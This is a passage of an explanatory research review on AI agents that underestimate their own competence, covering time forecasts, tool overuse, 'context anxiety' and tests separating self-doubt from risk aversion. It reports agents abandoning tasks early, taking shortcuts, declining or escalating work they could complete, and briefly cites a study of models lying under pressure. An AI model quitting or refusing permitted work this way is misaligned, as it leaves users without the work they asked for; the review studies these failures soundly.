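Garikaparthi suggests that models learn from training how long tasks take people but can't observe their own speed, which depends partly on their hardware. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly, but a later one provides some relevant evidence. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three newer agents to forecast their working time on 222 tasks, including question answering, programming and research. They measured the actual times in separate runs without a time limit.

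| Model | Forecasts that were too long | Average forecast ÷ actual time | Median actual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | about 3 | 6 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 1.4 | 10 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 1.3 | 13 minutes |

The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three. Individual forecasts were typically off, in either direction, by a factor of 3.8 for Sol, 2.9 for Astra and 2.6 for Fable. Most of Sol's error was therefore consistent overestimation, while Astra's and Fable's forecasts were often wrong but only slightly too long on average.

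In a preliminary test, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked how long a skilled person would take. Claude Fable 5's estimate for a person was about four times its estimate for itself, and Sol's was about three times. So these models don't simply reuse human times as their own estimates. They might start from a human time and shorten it too little, which would fit both results, but nobody has tested this.

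An agent that overestimates its working time is wrong about its continuation, and it underestimates its competence whenever time matters. Suppose an agent expects every job to take three times as long as it will, and accepts only jobs that it expects to finish within an hour. It will turn down every job that would take more than 20 minutes. The experiments did not show that any model behaves like this, because the forecasts had no effect on which tasks the agents attempted. An agent that forecasts badly may still control its time well. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Astra to work for a set period, it missed by a typical factor of only 1.18, though it sometimes finished early and waited until the time was up.

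### Using tools for questions they can answer unaided

A model with access to tools, such as a search engine or a program for running code, may use one for a question that it would have answered correctly by itself. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, call this *tool overuse* and measure it as:

overuse rate = α × β

On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, Llama-3.1-8B used a tool for more than half of the questions that it could answer correctly without one. Qian and colleagues trained models on examples that explain when a tool is necessary, which cut tool use by 24%.

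Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, found the same habit in larger and newer models. They selected the GSM8K questions that each model answered correctly at least half the time without tools, then gave the model the option of running code. Gemini 3 made 0.86 tool calls per question, and its accuracy fell from 98% to 86%. GPT-5.2 made 0.10 calls per question, and its accuracy fell from 99% to 95%. Some of these drops may be due to chance, because Zeng and colleagues selected the questions by how well the models had done without tools.

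Each model answered every question 1,024 times without tools, which gave a more precise measure of its accuracy on that question. High accuracy did little to reduce tool use. Qwen3-8B made an average of 2.2 tool calls even on questions that it answered correctly without tools more than 90% of the time.

Zeng and colleagues offer two explanations. A model may underestimate what it knows, or its training may have made tool calls free. In either case, they treat a call as worthwhile when:

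chance of success with the tool − chance without it > cost of the call ÷ reward for a correct answer

If the model underestimates its chance of answering correctly without the tool, it overestimates the left side. If training rewards only correct answers, the right side is zero, so even a tiny improvement justifies a call. A model trained this way can judge its own knowledge perfectly and still call a tool for almost every question.

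Zeng and colleagues found direct evidence for the effect of rewards. When training rewarded only correct answers, a 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per problem. They then changed the reward so that a correct answer earned 1 point minus 0.05 per call, while a wrong answer still lost 1 point. Under this rule, a model that is right 98% of the time without calls scores 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 on average, but only 0.95 if it makes one call that guarantees a correct answer. In tests, the new rule cut calls by 66.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 60.7% for a 32-billion-parameter one, with little change in accuracy.

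The evidence that models underestimate their knowledge is less direct. Zeng and colleagues trained models to prefer correct solutions with few tool calls over solutions with many. This reduced calls by 82.8% for ReTool-32B and 22.7% for Qwen3-8B, and slightly raised accuracy for both. But this training teaches a model to make fewer calls whether or not it changes the model's beliefs about itself, and they inferred those beliefs from tool use instead of asking the models about them. Tool overuse is therefore real, but its cause is uncertain. If self-doubt contributes, it is doubt about what the model knows now, not about how well it will act later.

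### Stopping because space seems to be running out

A language model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once. This text is its *context window*, which is measured in tokens and can fill up with instructions, commands and results during a long task. When the company Cognition adapted its programming agent, Devin, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it reported that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left (*Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5*, September 2025). When the model estimated that it was near the limit, it took shortcuts or left work unfinished, even with plenty of room remaining.

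Cognition called this "context anxiety" and worked around it by giving the model a window of a million tokens but capping its use at 200,000. The model then behaved normally. Since the change gave the model more apparent room, this suggests that its belief about space caused the earlier behaviour. However, this is one company's observation of an older model, published without measurements of the effect.

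Two errors can make an agent think it will run out of space. It may underestimate how much room is left, which is a mistake about its situation, or overestimate how much text it will need, which is a mistake about its own later behaviour. Cognition described the first error, so its account is not evidence of an underestimation gap. With the second error, an agent that has 60,000 tokens left for a task needing 50,000 could give up because it overestimates its needs by 24% and plans for 62,000.

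In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) looked for this error using 270 versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the largest puzzles, with 12 disks, took at least 4,095. A panel of language models read each solver's reasoning and identified the cases in which the solver gave up because the task seemed too long for its limits.

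| Model | Share of failures in which it gave up this way |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely gave up for this reason here, so the problem Cognition reported with that model may depend on the kind of work or on how the surrounding software presents the limit.

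When a model's reasoning contained such worries, it overestimated the tokens the task required by about 24%, whereas it otherwise underestimated them by 19%. Igbinedion and colleagues adjusted for differences between models and puzzle sizes and found that the worries were associated with 15% lower accuracy and, when the model solved the puzzle, the use of 54% more tokens. They conclude that overestimating the work leads models to give up.

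The measurement has a weakness, because the model gave its estimate after it had finished, and that estimate was compared with the tokens it had actually used. A model that gives up early uses few tokens, so even an accurate estimate of what a full solution would have required looks too high. The overestimate could therefore be partly a result of giving up rather than its cause.

Giving up also doesn't prove that a model could have solved the puzzle. Igbinedion and colleagues note that every puzzle fitted within the models' limits, but a model with enough room can still make a mistake somewhere in 4,095 moves. Their training experiment provides better evidence. Training a model on correct solutions without such worries reduced its own worries by more than half and made it more accurate than a model trained on all the correct solutions. This suggests that the worrying itself reduced accuracy,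 although the solutions without worries may also have used better methods.

More recent models still summarize their context earlier than they need to. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that could replace parts of their own history with summaries while they searched documents for answers. When told to consider this only once the window was 85% full, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro waited almost that long. Without that instruction, Kimi first summarized at a median of 29% of a 128,000-token budget, and DeepSeek at 40% of a 256,000-token budget. Claude Opus 5.5 started at 16% of a 128,000-token budget. The instruction made less difference to GPT-6.1 Sol.

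With budgets of 128,000 tokens or more, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower without the instruction than when the software summarized their history automatically. GPT and Opus showed no comparable change. The behaviour therefore persisted in 2026, but it reduced accuracy in only two of the four models.

Devoto and colleagues also call this context anxiety, but they did not ask the models to estimate how much space they had or would need. The standard set-up included a live indicator of how full the window was, so the models had little reason to misjudge the space left. The models may simply have learned to keep their history short. Devoto and colleagues note that Kimi K3's training penalized very long runs and suggest that this may have taught it to save tokens even when it had room, but they did not test that explanation.

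Opus 5.5 also showed behavior closer to what Cognition had described. With a 64,000-token budget, it usually answered and ended the task at the first warning about space, although it could have summarized its history and continued, as the other models mostly did. The warning was accurate this time, so Opus was not wrong about how much space it had left. It may have expected to work poorly from a summary, which would be a forecast of its later competence, or it may have had little practice with the summarizing tool.

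## How can underestimation be detected and told apart from risk aversion?

An agent's success rate on the tasks it accepts doesn't measure how it would do on the tasks it declines. Suppose success at a task is worth 1 point, failure 0 and declining 0.6, so the break-even chance of success is 60%. One agent underestimates its chances by 20 percentage points and attempts every task on which it estimates at least a 60% chance. Another estimates its chances correctly but dislikes risk, and attempts only tasks on which it has at least an 80% chance. Both agents attempt the tasks with a true chance of 80% or more, and they succeed equally often.

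*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that an agent whose estimates are all too low by some amount behaves like an agent with correct estimates and a threshold higher by the same amount. To tell underestimation from risk aversion, a tester needs to know how often the agent would succeed at the tasks it declines (p), how often it believes it would succeed (p̂), and its threshold, which is the lowest chance of success at which it is willing to try (τ). The agent underestimates itself if p̂ is below p, and it is risk averse if τ is above the break-even chance.

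### Forced attempts

In a *forced attempt*, the tester asks the agent for a forecast on every task, lets it accept or decline each one, and then makes it attempt a random sample of the tasks it declined.

Suppose the agent's average forecast for the 120 tasks in the sample was 45%, and it completes 84 of them, or 70%. If the forecasts had been right, it would have completed about 54, and chance would rarely have changed that number by more than 11. The 95% interval for the true success rate is about 62% to 78%. This is all above the break-even chance of 60%, so declining these tasks was a mistake that lost the agent about 0.1 points per task on average. With only 40 tasks and the same success rate, the interval would be 56% to 84%. The forecasts would still be clearly too low, but because the interval includes 60%, it would not show that the agent should have accepted the tasks.

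Even if the agent's average success rate is 70%, some tasks may not have been worth attempting. It might have a 90% chance of success on half the tasks and a 50% chance on the rest, which it was right to decline. Repeating each task several times would reveal this.

Forecasts can also be too low on declined tasks without being too low in general. Suppose an agent's true chance of success is 50% on half of its tasks and 70% on the others, and its forecasts are 20 points too high or too low at random. It declines tasks when it forecasts 30% or 50% and accepts them when it forecasts 70% or 90%. Its true chance of success averages 60% in both groups. Its forecasts are 20 points too low on declined tasks, 20 points too high on accepted tasks, and correct on average. The tester can tell that this agent is imprecise rather than pessimistic by checking its forecasts for accepted tasks too.

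The result also depends on how much of the project the tester forces the agent to do. In the 8-step project described earlier, an agent that starts and then quits after one step averages 0.475, while one that keeps going averages 0.663. Forcing only the start measures what the agent would actually do, which is what the underestimation gap refers to, whereas forbidding it to quit measures what it could do.

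The success rate on declined tasks will be too high if the tester picks ones that look manageable instead of sampling at random, and too low if the agent makes little effort on tasks it didn't choose. A high success rate is therefore strong evidence that the agent is competent, but a low one could mean that it wasn't trying. Comparing the time it spends on forced tasks with the time it spends on similar tasks it accepted gives some indication of its effort.

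Forced attempts can show roughly how well a model would do on questions it declines, but not necessarily why it declines them. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) first made GPT-4o answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and it got 63.7% right. When they repeated the questions with an option to abstain, it answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on 56.6%. If its answers had otherwise stayed the same, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined, though this figure is rough because its preferred answer changed in 18% of cases. In the prompt, the researchers had also warned the model that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". The forced answers therefore can't show whether GPT-4o declined because it doubted its answers or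 because it was following the warning.

### A lottery in place of the task

A tester can find out why an agent declines a task by offering it a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose the agent in the 120-task example chooses a lottery that pays 1 point with a 60% chance over the sure 0.6 points. Since it accepts a 60% chance here, it must believe that its chance on the declined tasks is lower. It completes 70% of those tasks, so it underestimates itself. If it instead refuses a lottery with a 70% chance, it is risk averse and would have declined the tasks even with a correct forecast.

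The risk-averse agent may underestimate itself as well. To check, the tester can have it choose directly between the task and a lottery with the same prize. If u(1) and u(0) are how much the agent values winning and not winning, and x is the lottery's chance, the task looks better when:

p̂ · u(1) + (1 − p̂) · u(0) > x · u(1) + (1 − x) · u(0)

This simplifies to p̂ > x, so the agent's attitude to risk cancels out. The tester finds p̂ by varying x until the agent switches. Varying x in a choice between the lottery and the sure payoff gives τ in the same way. The tester should make the agent do the task in either case and let it choose only whether the task or the lottery determines its payoff. Otherwise, it might pick the lottery to avoid the work.

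Economists have long used such choices to measure people's confidence. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters Controlling for Control* traces the idea to a 1961 proposal by Smith, and warns that people may bet on themselves because they like being in control, which makes them appear more confident than they are. This bias hides underestimation, so someone who prefers a 60% lottery to a task they complete 70% of the time probably underestimates themselves.

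Asking how much sure money a bet is worth is less reliable, because the answer mixes self-doubt with risk aversion. Suppose someone who succeeds 70% of the time values a $10 bet on their success at $4.50. If they were risk-neutral, this would imply a self-estimate of 45%, which is 25 points too low. But if they also value a 60% chance of $10 at $4.50, their self-estimate is 60%, and risk aversion explains 15 of those 25 points. *How do risk attitudes affect measured confidence?* (Murad, Sefton and Starmer, 2016) reports an experiment in which valuations of bets in sure money showed general underconfidence, which shrank but did not disappear after adjusting for people's attitudes to risk.

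When Murad and colleagues simply asked people how confident they were, they were underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones. A tester who uses only easy tasks may therefore find that an agent underestimates itself, even if it doesn't do so in its usual work.

The prize also has to depend only on the agent's own success. Protte (2025), in *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance*, repeated and adapted an experiment by Hoelzl and Rustichini in which people voted on whether to award a bonus by performance or by lottery. In the original, most people apparently expected to do worse than others on difficult tasks with money at stake. But people's votes also depend on what they think of their rivals, so the votes can't show that people underestimated their own performance.

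### Giving the rest of the task to another agent

An agent might accept a lottery with a 70% chance of winning but refuse the task because it doubts its own later work, or because it thinks the task would fail whoever did it. Comparing the two choices doesn't separate these explanations, because the lottery removes uncertainty about the world as well as about the agent's later work. To separate them, the tester can keep the agent's first step and replace the rest of its work with a continuation of known quality.

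Take the software agent that applies a workaround worth 4 points instead of starting a rewrite worth 10. The tester offers to let another agent, which is equally skilled, finish the rewrite. If the software agent has only one reason for refusing, its choices should be:

| Reason for refusing | 70% chance of 10 points | Rewrite finished by the other agent | Rewrite finished by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
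| It underestimates its later work | accepts | accepts | refuses |
| It thinks users will reject any new version | accepts | refuses | refuses |
| It is strongly risk averse | refuses | refuses | refuses |

The tester should describe how the other agent works but not state its success rate on this task. Being told "70%" would override the software agent's belief about the users and turn the offer into another lottery. The cleanest replacement is a copy of the agent itself, presented as somebody else. With b for the world as the agent believes it to be, the two offers then differ in value by:

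γ [V(s′; π, b) − V(s′; m, b)]

Only the self-model differs between the two terms, but the agent may also misjudge other agents. If it overrates a colleague, it will start the rewrite with that colleague even though it judges itself correctly, so the tester should also check its forecasts of the colleague's success.

The same change would expose predictor-policy incoherence in the three-card game, where the model trained on random players opens with a diamond only a third of the time. If it were trained instead on games in which players chose the opening card at random and a strong partner always followed with two diamonds, conditioning on winning would make it open with a diamond two thirds of the time. The model would play the later cards well in either case, so the difference comes from its forecast of what follows the opening.

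### Results that keep beating the forecast

Forced attempts and special offers disturb the agent's work. A less disruptive test is to compare the value the agent predicts with the return it gets. The two agents at the start of this section succeed equally often, but on a task with a 90% chance of success, the underestimator predicts 70% while the risk-averse agent predicts 90%. Over many tasks, only the underestimator consistently does better than it predicted.

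The comparison can also show where in a task the error arises. After each step, let the surprise be:

δ = r + γ V(s′) − V(s)

V is the agent's own estimate. If the agent is right about the world, the average δ equals the advantage of the action it took, as described earlier. The average is about 0.03 at the first step of the 6-step project, and it would be zero if the agent's forecast of itself were also right.

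An agent may also consistently do better than it predicted because its environment is more favorable than it expected, or because it has improved since it made the forecast. The test misses agents that never attempt the tasks where they underestimate their competence, like the trapped Self-AIXI agent.

Random forecast errors can hide underestimation even when the agent attempts some tasks. Suppose the imprecise agent from the forced-attempt example made all of its forecasts 20 points lower. With a break-even chance of 60%, it would accept only the tasks for which it forecasts 70%, and its true chance on those is 70%. Its success rate on accepted tasks would then match its forecasts, even though its forecasts across all tasks are 20 points too low on average.

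### Separating self-estimates from thresholds in language models

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju adapted the idea of a known chance to language models. They had eight models make predictions, such as whether a loan application had been approved, and then choose whether to act on the prediction or *escalate* the decision to a human. In most runs, the prompt included a signal of known accuracy, for instance that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju plotted how often each model escalated at each accuracy, fitted a line, and defined the model's threshold as the accuracy at which it escalated half the time.

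They then removed the signal. If a model escalated as often without a signal as it did with one that was 85% accurate, they took 85% as the model's estimate of its own accuracy.

The models' estimates of their own accuracy were too high in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition, but Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini underestimated themselves in most conditions. The thresholds had little to do with these estimates. Mixtral 8x7B put its own accuracy at 97%, when the models actually averaged between 75% and 80%. Yet its threshold was above 100%, so by the fitted line it would escalate most decisions even with a perfect signal. GPT-5-mini underestimated itself by as much as 38 points on one set of loan decisions, but it acted readily, with a threshold of 53%. Counting escalations would therefore have wrongly identified Mixtral as the model that underestimated itself.

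The prompts in these runs included no costs, so a high threshold wasn't necessarily a mistake. The self-estimates are also uncertain because the signal gave the accuracy of a simple rule, not of the model, and a model might escalate more without a signal just because it has less information. Each task was a single prediction, so the study measured doubts about present skill, not about performance on later steps.

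### Changing a model's confidence from the inside

If low confidence causes refusals, lowering a model's confidence should make it refuse more often. Kumaran and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 27B by changing its internal activity. From questions it had answered correctly, they selected 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which it barely did. They used the average difference in internal activity between the two groups as a direction to add or subtract while the model answered 500 other questions.

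Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when its confidence was lowered as far as the experiment allowed, and on 7.0% when it was raised as far. In the paper's analysis, changes in the model's confidence accounted for about 67% of the effect, and changes in how it turned confidence into a decision accounted for about 26%. Based on the reported accuracies, Gemma got about half of the questions that it answered only with raised confidence right, compared with 25% for guessing. Lowering its confidence therefore made it abstain on questions that it had a fair chance of answering correctly.

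A weakness of the experiment is that the direction may partly represent the model's tendency to abstain, because Kumaran and colleagues built it by comparing the model's confidence in its answer with its confidence in abstaining.

An experiment with GPT-4o separated confidence from the decision rule by telling the model to answer only if its confidence was above a stated level. When that level was 46%, the model still abstained half the time at a confidence of 80%. Its confidence estimates were approximately calibrated after an adjustment, so this caution came mainly from the decision rule.

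### Refusals that have nothing to do with the odds

Some language models decline to answer for reasons other than self-doubt or risk aversion. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told 12 versions of small open models that a correct answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one nothing, and an abstention t points. A model should then answer only if its chance of being right is above t. With t at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With this instruction, increasing t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points instead of raising it.

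Moon also told each model the chance that its answer was correct and asked it whether to give that answer. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring t and 1 means following the rule exactly. Since they barely used the stated payoffs even when told the odds, a lottery test would reveal neither self-doubt nor risk aversion in them.

Mentioning the payoffs can also change the probabilities a model gives. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked small models for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out, before mentioning any decision. In a new session, they added the payoffs and asked for both a probability and a choice. The models often changed their probabilities, and also made choices that didn't follow from the probabilities they had just given. A tester should ask for a forecast both before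 and after revealing the stakes, because an agent may underestimate itself only when failure would have serious consequences.

The lottery and the task should also use the same wording, because wording can change how much certainty a model demands. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, presented the same decisions to models as a bet, as a pair of error costs and as a required probability. Weaker models often demanded more certainty when the choice looked like a bet, though this effect was largely absent in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder note that the effect could be read as risk aversion that applies only to bets. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) also found that models' attitudes to risk were unstable when the prompt gave chances in words, so a lottery should state its chance as a number.

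*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) asked models to answer questions and rate their confidence, and only later let them withdraw their answers. The ratings better predicted which answers a model would withdraw than which were wrong. So when an agent forecasts that it will probably fail and then refuses a task, the forecast may partly reflect a readiness to refuse, rather than an estimate that led to the refusal. The probabilities that models assigned to their answers didn't show this pattern consistently, so they are a useful second measure for a tester who can see them.

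Stable confidence doesn't guarantee that a model will abstain when it should. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models' stated confidence stayed about the same as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but they didn't abstain more often, and their scores on difficult questions fell below zero.

### Inferring the self-model from behaviour alone

When a tester can only watch an agent, its behaviour alone doesn't show what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns the reward into a policy. They prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy.

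If the software agent always applies workarounds, it may want points and underestimate itself. It may also want workarounds for their own sake and plan perfectly, or want to lose points and plan badly. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because "it wants to do whatever it does" is usually simpler than a realistic goal combined with a realistic bias. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions that can't be inferred from any amount of behaviour.

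Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested two such assumptions, that the observer knows the agent's rewards in some tasks and that the agent is close to optimal. They simulated agents crossing a grid where each move could slip sideways. Their "underconfident" agent overestimated the chance of slipping and took long detours around squares with penalties. It misjudged the world rather than its own later skill, but an agent that expected to steer badly could take the same detours.

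A program watched this agent, inferred its rewards and then planned with them. It collected about 87% of the best possible reward when it learned the agent's planning from tasks with known rewards, and about 88% when it assumed the agent was either near-optimal or fully optimal. Without the known rewards or any such assumption, it collected almost nothing. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality works well in such cases because an agent that eventually reaches the best square reveals that square's location. So an observer can infer a cautious agent's rewards without learning why it is cautious.

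If the rewards are known, the observer can look for the agent's false beliefs. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) assumed that people usually choose the action that seems best to them, and searched for the beliefs about how the controls worked that made people's actions most likely. In a study of 12 people playing the spacecraft-landing game Lunar Lander, the inferred beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. The method needs several tasks with different goals, because with only one, an observer could explain any behavior by supposing that the player expects every action to lead straight to the goal.

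The same approach could search for a self-model by treating m as the unknown:

P(a | s) = exp Q(s, a; m) / Σ exp Q(s, a′; m)

The sum is over all available actions a′. The observer would pick the m that makes the observed choices most likely. But if the formula leaves out risk aversion, a risk-averse agent will look like one that underestimates itself.

The underestimating agent in the project example accepts projects of up to six steps and refuses all longer ones. An agent that knows its true success rate of 95% per step, but demands at least a 70% chance of completing a project, makes the same choices, so these choices can't be used to tell the two agents apart. Offering each agent a choice between a sure 0.5 points and a single draw with a 60% chance of winning would distinguish them, because only the underestimating agent would take the draw.

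## How can it be corrected, and when should it be left alone?

The right correction depends on where the agent's low estimate comes from. Several causes have remedies of their own:

| Source of the low estimate | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A predictive model learned from weaker players | Retrain it on the agent's own games |
| The values assume random moves that the agent no longer makes | Phase out the random moves slowly, or learn values that assume the best next action |
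| The plan fixes every later action in advance | Plan with feedback, so that later actions can respond to events |
| The planner assumes a weak or outdated continuation | Look further ahead, or assume a better or newer policy |
| The agent never attempts the tasks it doubts | Add some random exploration, or force attempts |

A designer can replace a fixed plan or a weak continuation without running the agent. Missing experience is harder to fix, because the agent can gain it only through attempts that it declines to make.

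### Trials with limited downside

The agent can get the missing experience by attempting tasks where failure does little harm. The software agent, for instance, could practise on a copy of the program that nobody uses.

Suppose success is worth 1 point, failure 0 and declining 0.6, so the break-even chance is 60%. The agent expects to succeed 45% of the time, and it holds this belief as firmly as if it had already seen 10 attempts, 4.5 of them successful. It then makes 20 trial attempts and succeeds in 14. Its new estimate is:

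(4.5 + 14) / (10 + 20) = 61.7%

This is just above the break-even chance, so the agent starts accepting such tasks. With 13 successes, its estimate would have been 58.3%, and the agent would have kept declining them.

The agent would not have run these trials unprompted. It estimates that an attempt is worth 0.45 points and declining is worth 0.6, so it would expect to lose 3 points by attempting 20 real tasks. Somebody else has to order the trials unless the agent counts the value of what it might learn.

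The number of trials it takes depends on how firmly the agent holds its belief. If an estimate of p̂ is worth N trials, the true success rate is p and the break-even chance is b, the estimate reaches b after about this many trials:

n = N (b − p̂) / (p − b)

With a true rate of 70%, the agent above needs about 15 trials. If its belief were worth 100 trials, it would need 150. If its true rate were only 62%, it would need 75 trials even with the weaker belief, but would gain only 0.02 points per task from accepting. For a given prior belief, the mistakes that lose the most points per task are therefore the quickest to correct.

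Luck matters too. An agent with a true rate of 70% has only a 61% chance of getting at least 14 successes in 20 trials. With 40 trials it needs at least 26 successes, and its chance rises to about 81%. An agent whose true rate really is 45% has about a 2% chance of getting at least 14 successes in 20. In this example, 20 trials are much more likely to leave a capable agent pessimistic than to make a weak one overconfident.

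A harmless trial may also leave out the step the agent doubts it can do. A copy of the program has no users, so practising on it doesn't test whether the agent can move users to a new version. To test that step while limiting the damage, the designer could have the agent move 1% of the real users first and keep the old version ready.

### Optimism under uncertainty

An agent can run such trials without being told to if it uses *optimism under uncertainty*, which means valuing each option by the most favourable hypothesis it still considers plausible. If the option turns out well, the agent keeps choosing it. If not, the bad results make the favourable hypothesis implausible and the agent tries another option.

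One version of the software agent described earlier believes there is an 80% chance that its success rate on rewrites is 20%, and a 20% chance that it is 70%. If it considers the most likely hypothesis first and adds others until they cover more than 95% of its belief, it initially includes both. An optimistic agent then assumes the 70% rate, values a rewrite at 7 points, and starts one because the workaround is worth only 4. If its first two rewrites fail, its belief in the 70% rate drops to about 3%, so it discards that hypothesis and returns to the workaround. An agent whose true success rate is 70% has a 9% chance of giving up at this point.

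A pessimist with the same hypotheses values each option by the least favourable hypothesis, so it values a rewrite at 2 points and never starts. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed a pessimistic agent by reversing Sunehag and Hutter's (2015) optimistic one. They explain that optimism is meant to encourage exploration and pessimism to discourage novelty.

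Optimism is dangerous when mistakes can't be undone. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether a failed rewrite would be harmless or would destroy the users' data. An optimistic agent assumes it would be harmless, and if that is wrong, it learns so only after a failed rewrite has destroyed the data. It will also keep trying unfamiliar options as long as each might be the best, including any that would permanently end its work.

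A designer can reduce this danger by making the agent optimistic about its chance of success and pessimistic about the harm from failing. Such an agent would readily practise on a copy of the program, but it would leave the users' data alone until it had other evidence, such as a tested backup, that a failure there could be undone.

### Training a model to judge its own ability

Developers can also train a language model to judge which tasks it can do. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) taught six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to decide, before attempting an answer, whether to solve a question or delegate it to a stronger model.

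To find the right choices, Yang and colleagues first had each model answer every question five times. They labelled a mathematics question as solvable if at least one answer was correct. They required three correct answers for multiple-choice science questions, which are easier to guess.

They then compared two kinds of training. In supervised training, the model learned to imitate the correct choices, with or without a written explanation. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own explanation and choice, and earned 1 point if the choice matched the label and lost 1 point if it didn't.

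Reinforcement learning worked better overall. The main score runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising solvable and unsolvable questions. Across the six models, reinforcement learning raised it from 0.49–0.74 to 0.75–0.89 in mathematics and from 0.42–0.55 to 0.57–0.69 in science. The models' ability to answer the questions stayed about the same. Supervised training on the labels alone reduced the models' accuracy, on average, to 34% of its original level in mathematics and 20% in science.

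The improved judgement was also useful for deciding which questions to delegate. One model with 4 billion parameters answered 69% of the mathematics questions correctly by itself. When it delegated the 73 of 490 questions it judged too hard, the combined accuracy was 80%. Delegating the same number at random would have given 72%.

The training seems to have taught the models something about themselves, not just which questions are hard. Yang and colleagues tested two of the models, whose self-assessment training had covered only mathematics or science, on 722 programming problems. The models' choices followed their own success rates more closely than an unrelated model's success rates. The correlation with their own results was between 0.22 and 0.32 after adjusting for the other model's results, while the correlation with the other model's results was at most 0.09 after adjusting for their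 own.

Without such training, models seem to know little about themselves in particular. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations of capability and of conduct such as lying under pressure. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated with what they did at only 0.24 on average. When they were asked instead about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. If a model's self-estimate is really an estimate for AI systems in general, an unusually capable model could underestimate itself, though Blandfort and Pawar did not test for this.

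It is also unclear whether Yang and colleagues' method would correct underestimation. Every model they tested with a prompt alone chose to solve more questions than it answered correctly, so the error to correct was overconfidence. The reward treats both errors alike, but a model that always declines might not learn from it. The method compares 16 responses to the same question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If all 16 contain the same choice, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

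Yang and colleagues ran into the opposite problem in the experiment. After ordinary reinforcement learning, one model with 8 billion parameters still chose to solve 484 of the 490 mathematics questions. They fixed this by starting the training on questions where the model's 16 choices were not all the same, after which it chose to solve 426. A model that declined every question would need a similar fix, because it would never make the choice the training is supposed to reinforce.

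Nobody knows how long the new ability lasts. Yang and colleagues tested the models against fresh attempts after the self-assessment training, but did not train them on something unrelated and test them again. The results on programming problems show that the ability carries over to a new subject, but not that it survives later changes to the model. The tasks were also single questions, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn to predict how well it will do on a long project.

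### How corrections go wrong

A correction can make the agent overconfident. If a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, it has a 67% chance of getting at least one correct answer in five attempts. The rule for mathematics would therefore usually label the question solvable. This is reasonable if the model will have five attempts and something can recognise the correct answer, but with only one attempt the model will fail four times out of five. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch, and in a separate experiment they rewarded models according to the average result of a single attempt.

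Experience usually corrects overconfidence, but that is little comfort if the first failure does permanent damage.

Training can also make a correct self-estimate out of date. Yang and colleagues followed one model through three rounds of supervised training on science questions. Its choices increasingly matched the original labels, but its accuracy on the questions collapsed, so by the end it was judging its earlier ability rather than its current one. Blandfort and Pawar found something similar when they trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. The training changed that behaviour, so the models' self-descriptions were partly out of date.

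In Yang and colleagues' example, the old estimate became too high because the model's ability fell. If training raises a model's ability, the old estimate becomes too low, and the correction creates a new underestimate. Developers therefore need to remeasure a model's self-estimates after every round of training.

Developers could also keep the forecast outside the model, where they can update it without changing the model's behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar gave Claude Sonnet 4 a record of another model's past behaviour. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with that model's behaviour in new situations, compared with 0.19 when that model made predictions from its own record. However, a correlation measures only whether forecasts rise and fall with the results. Forecasts that are all 20 points too low can still have a perfect correlation, so developers would also have to compare the average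 forecast with the average result.

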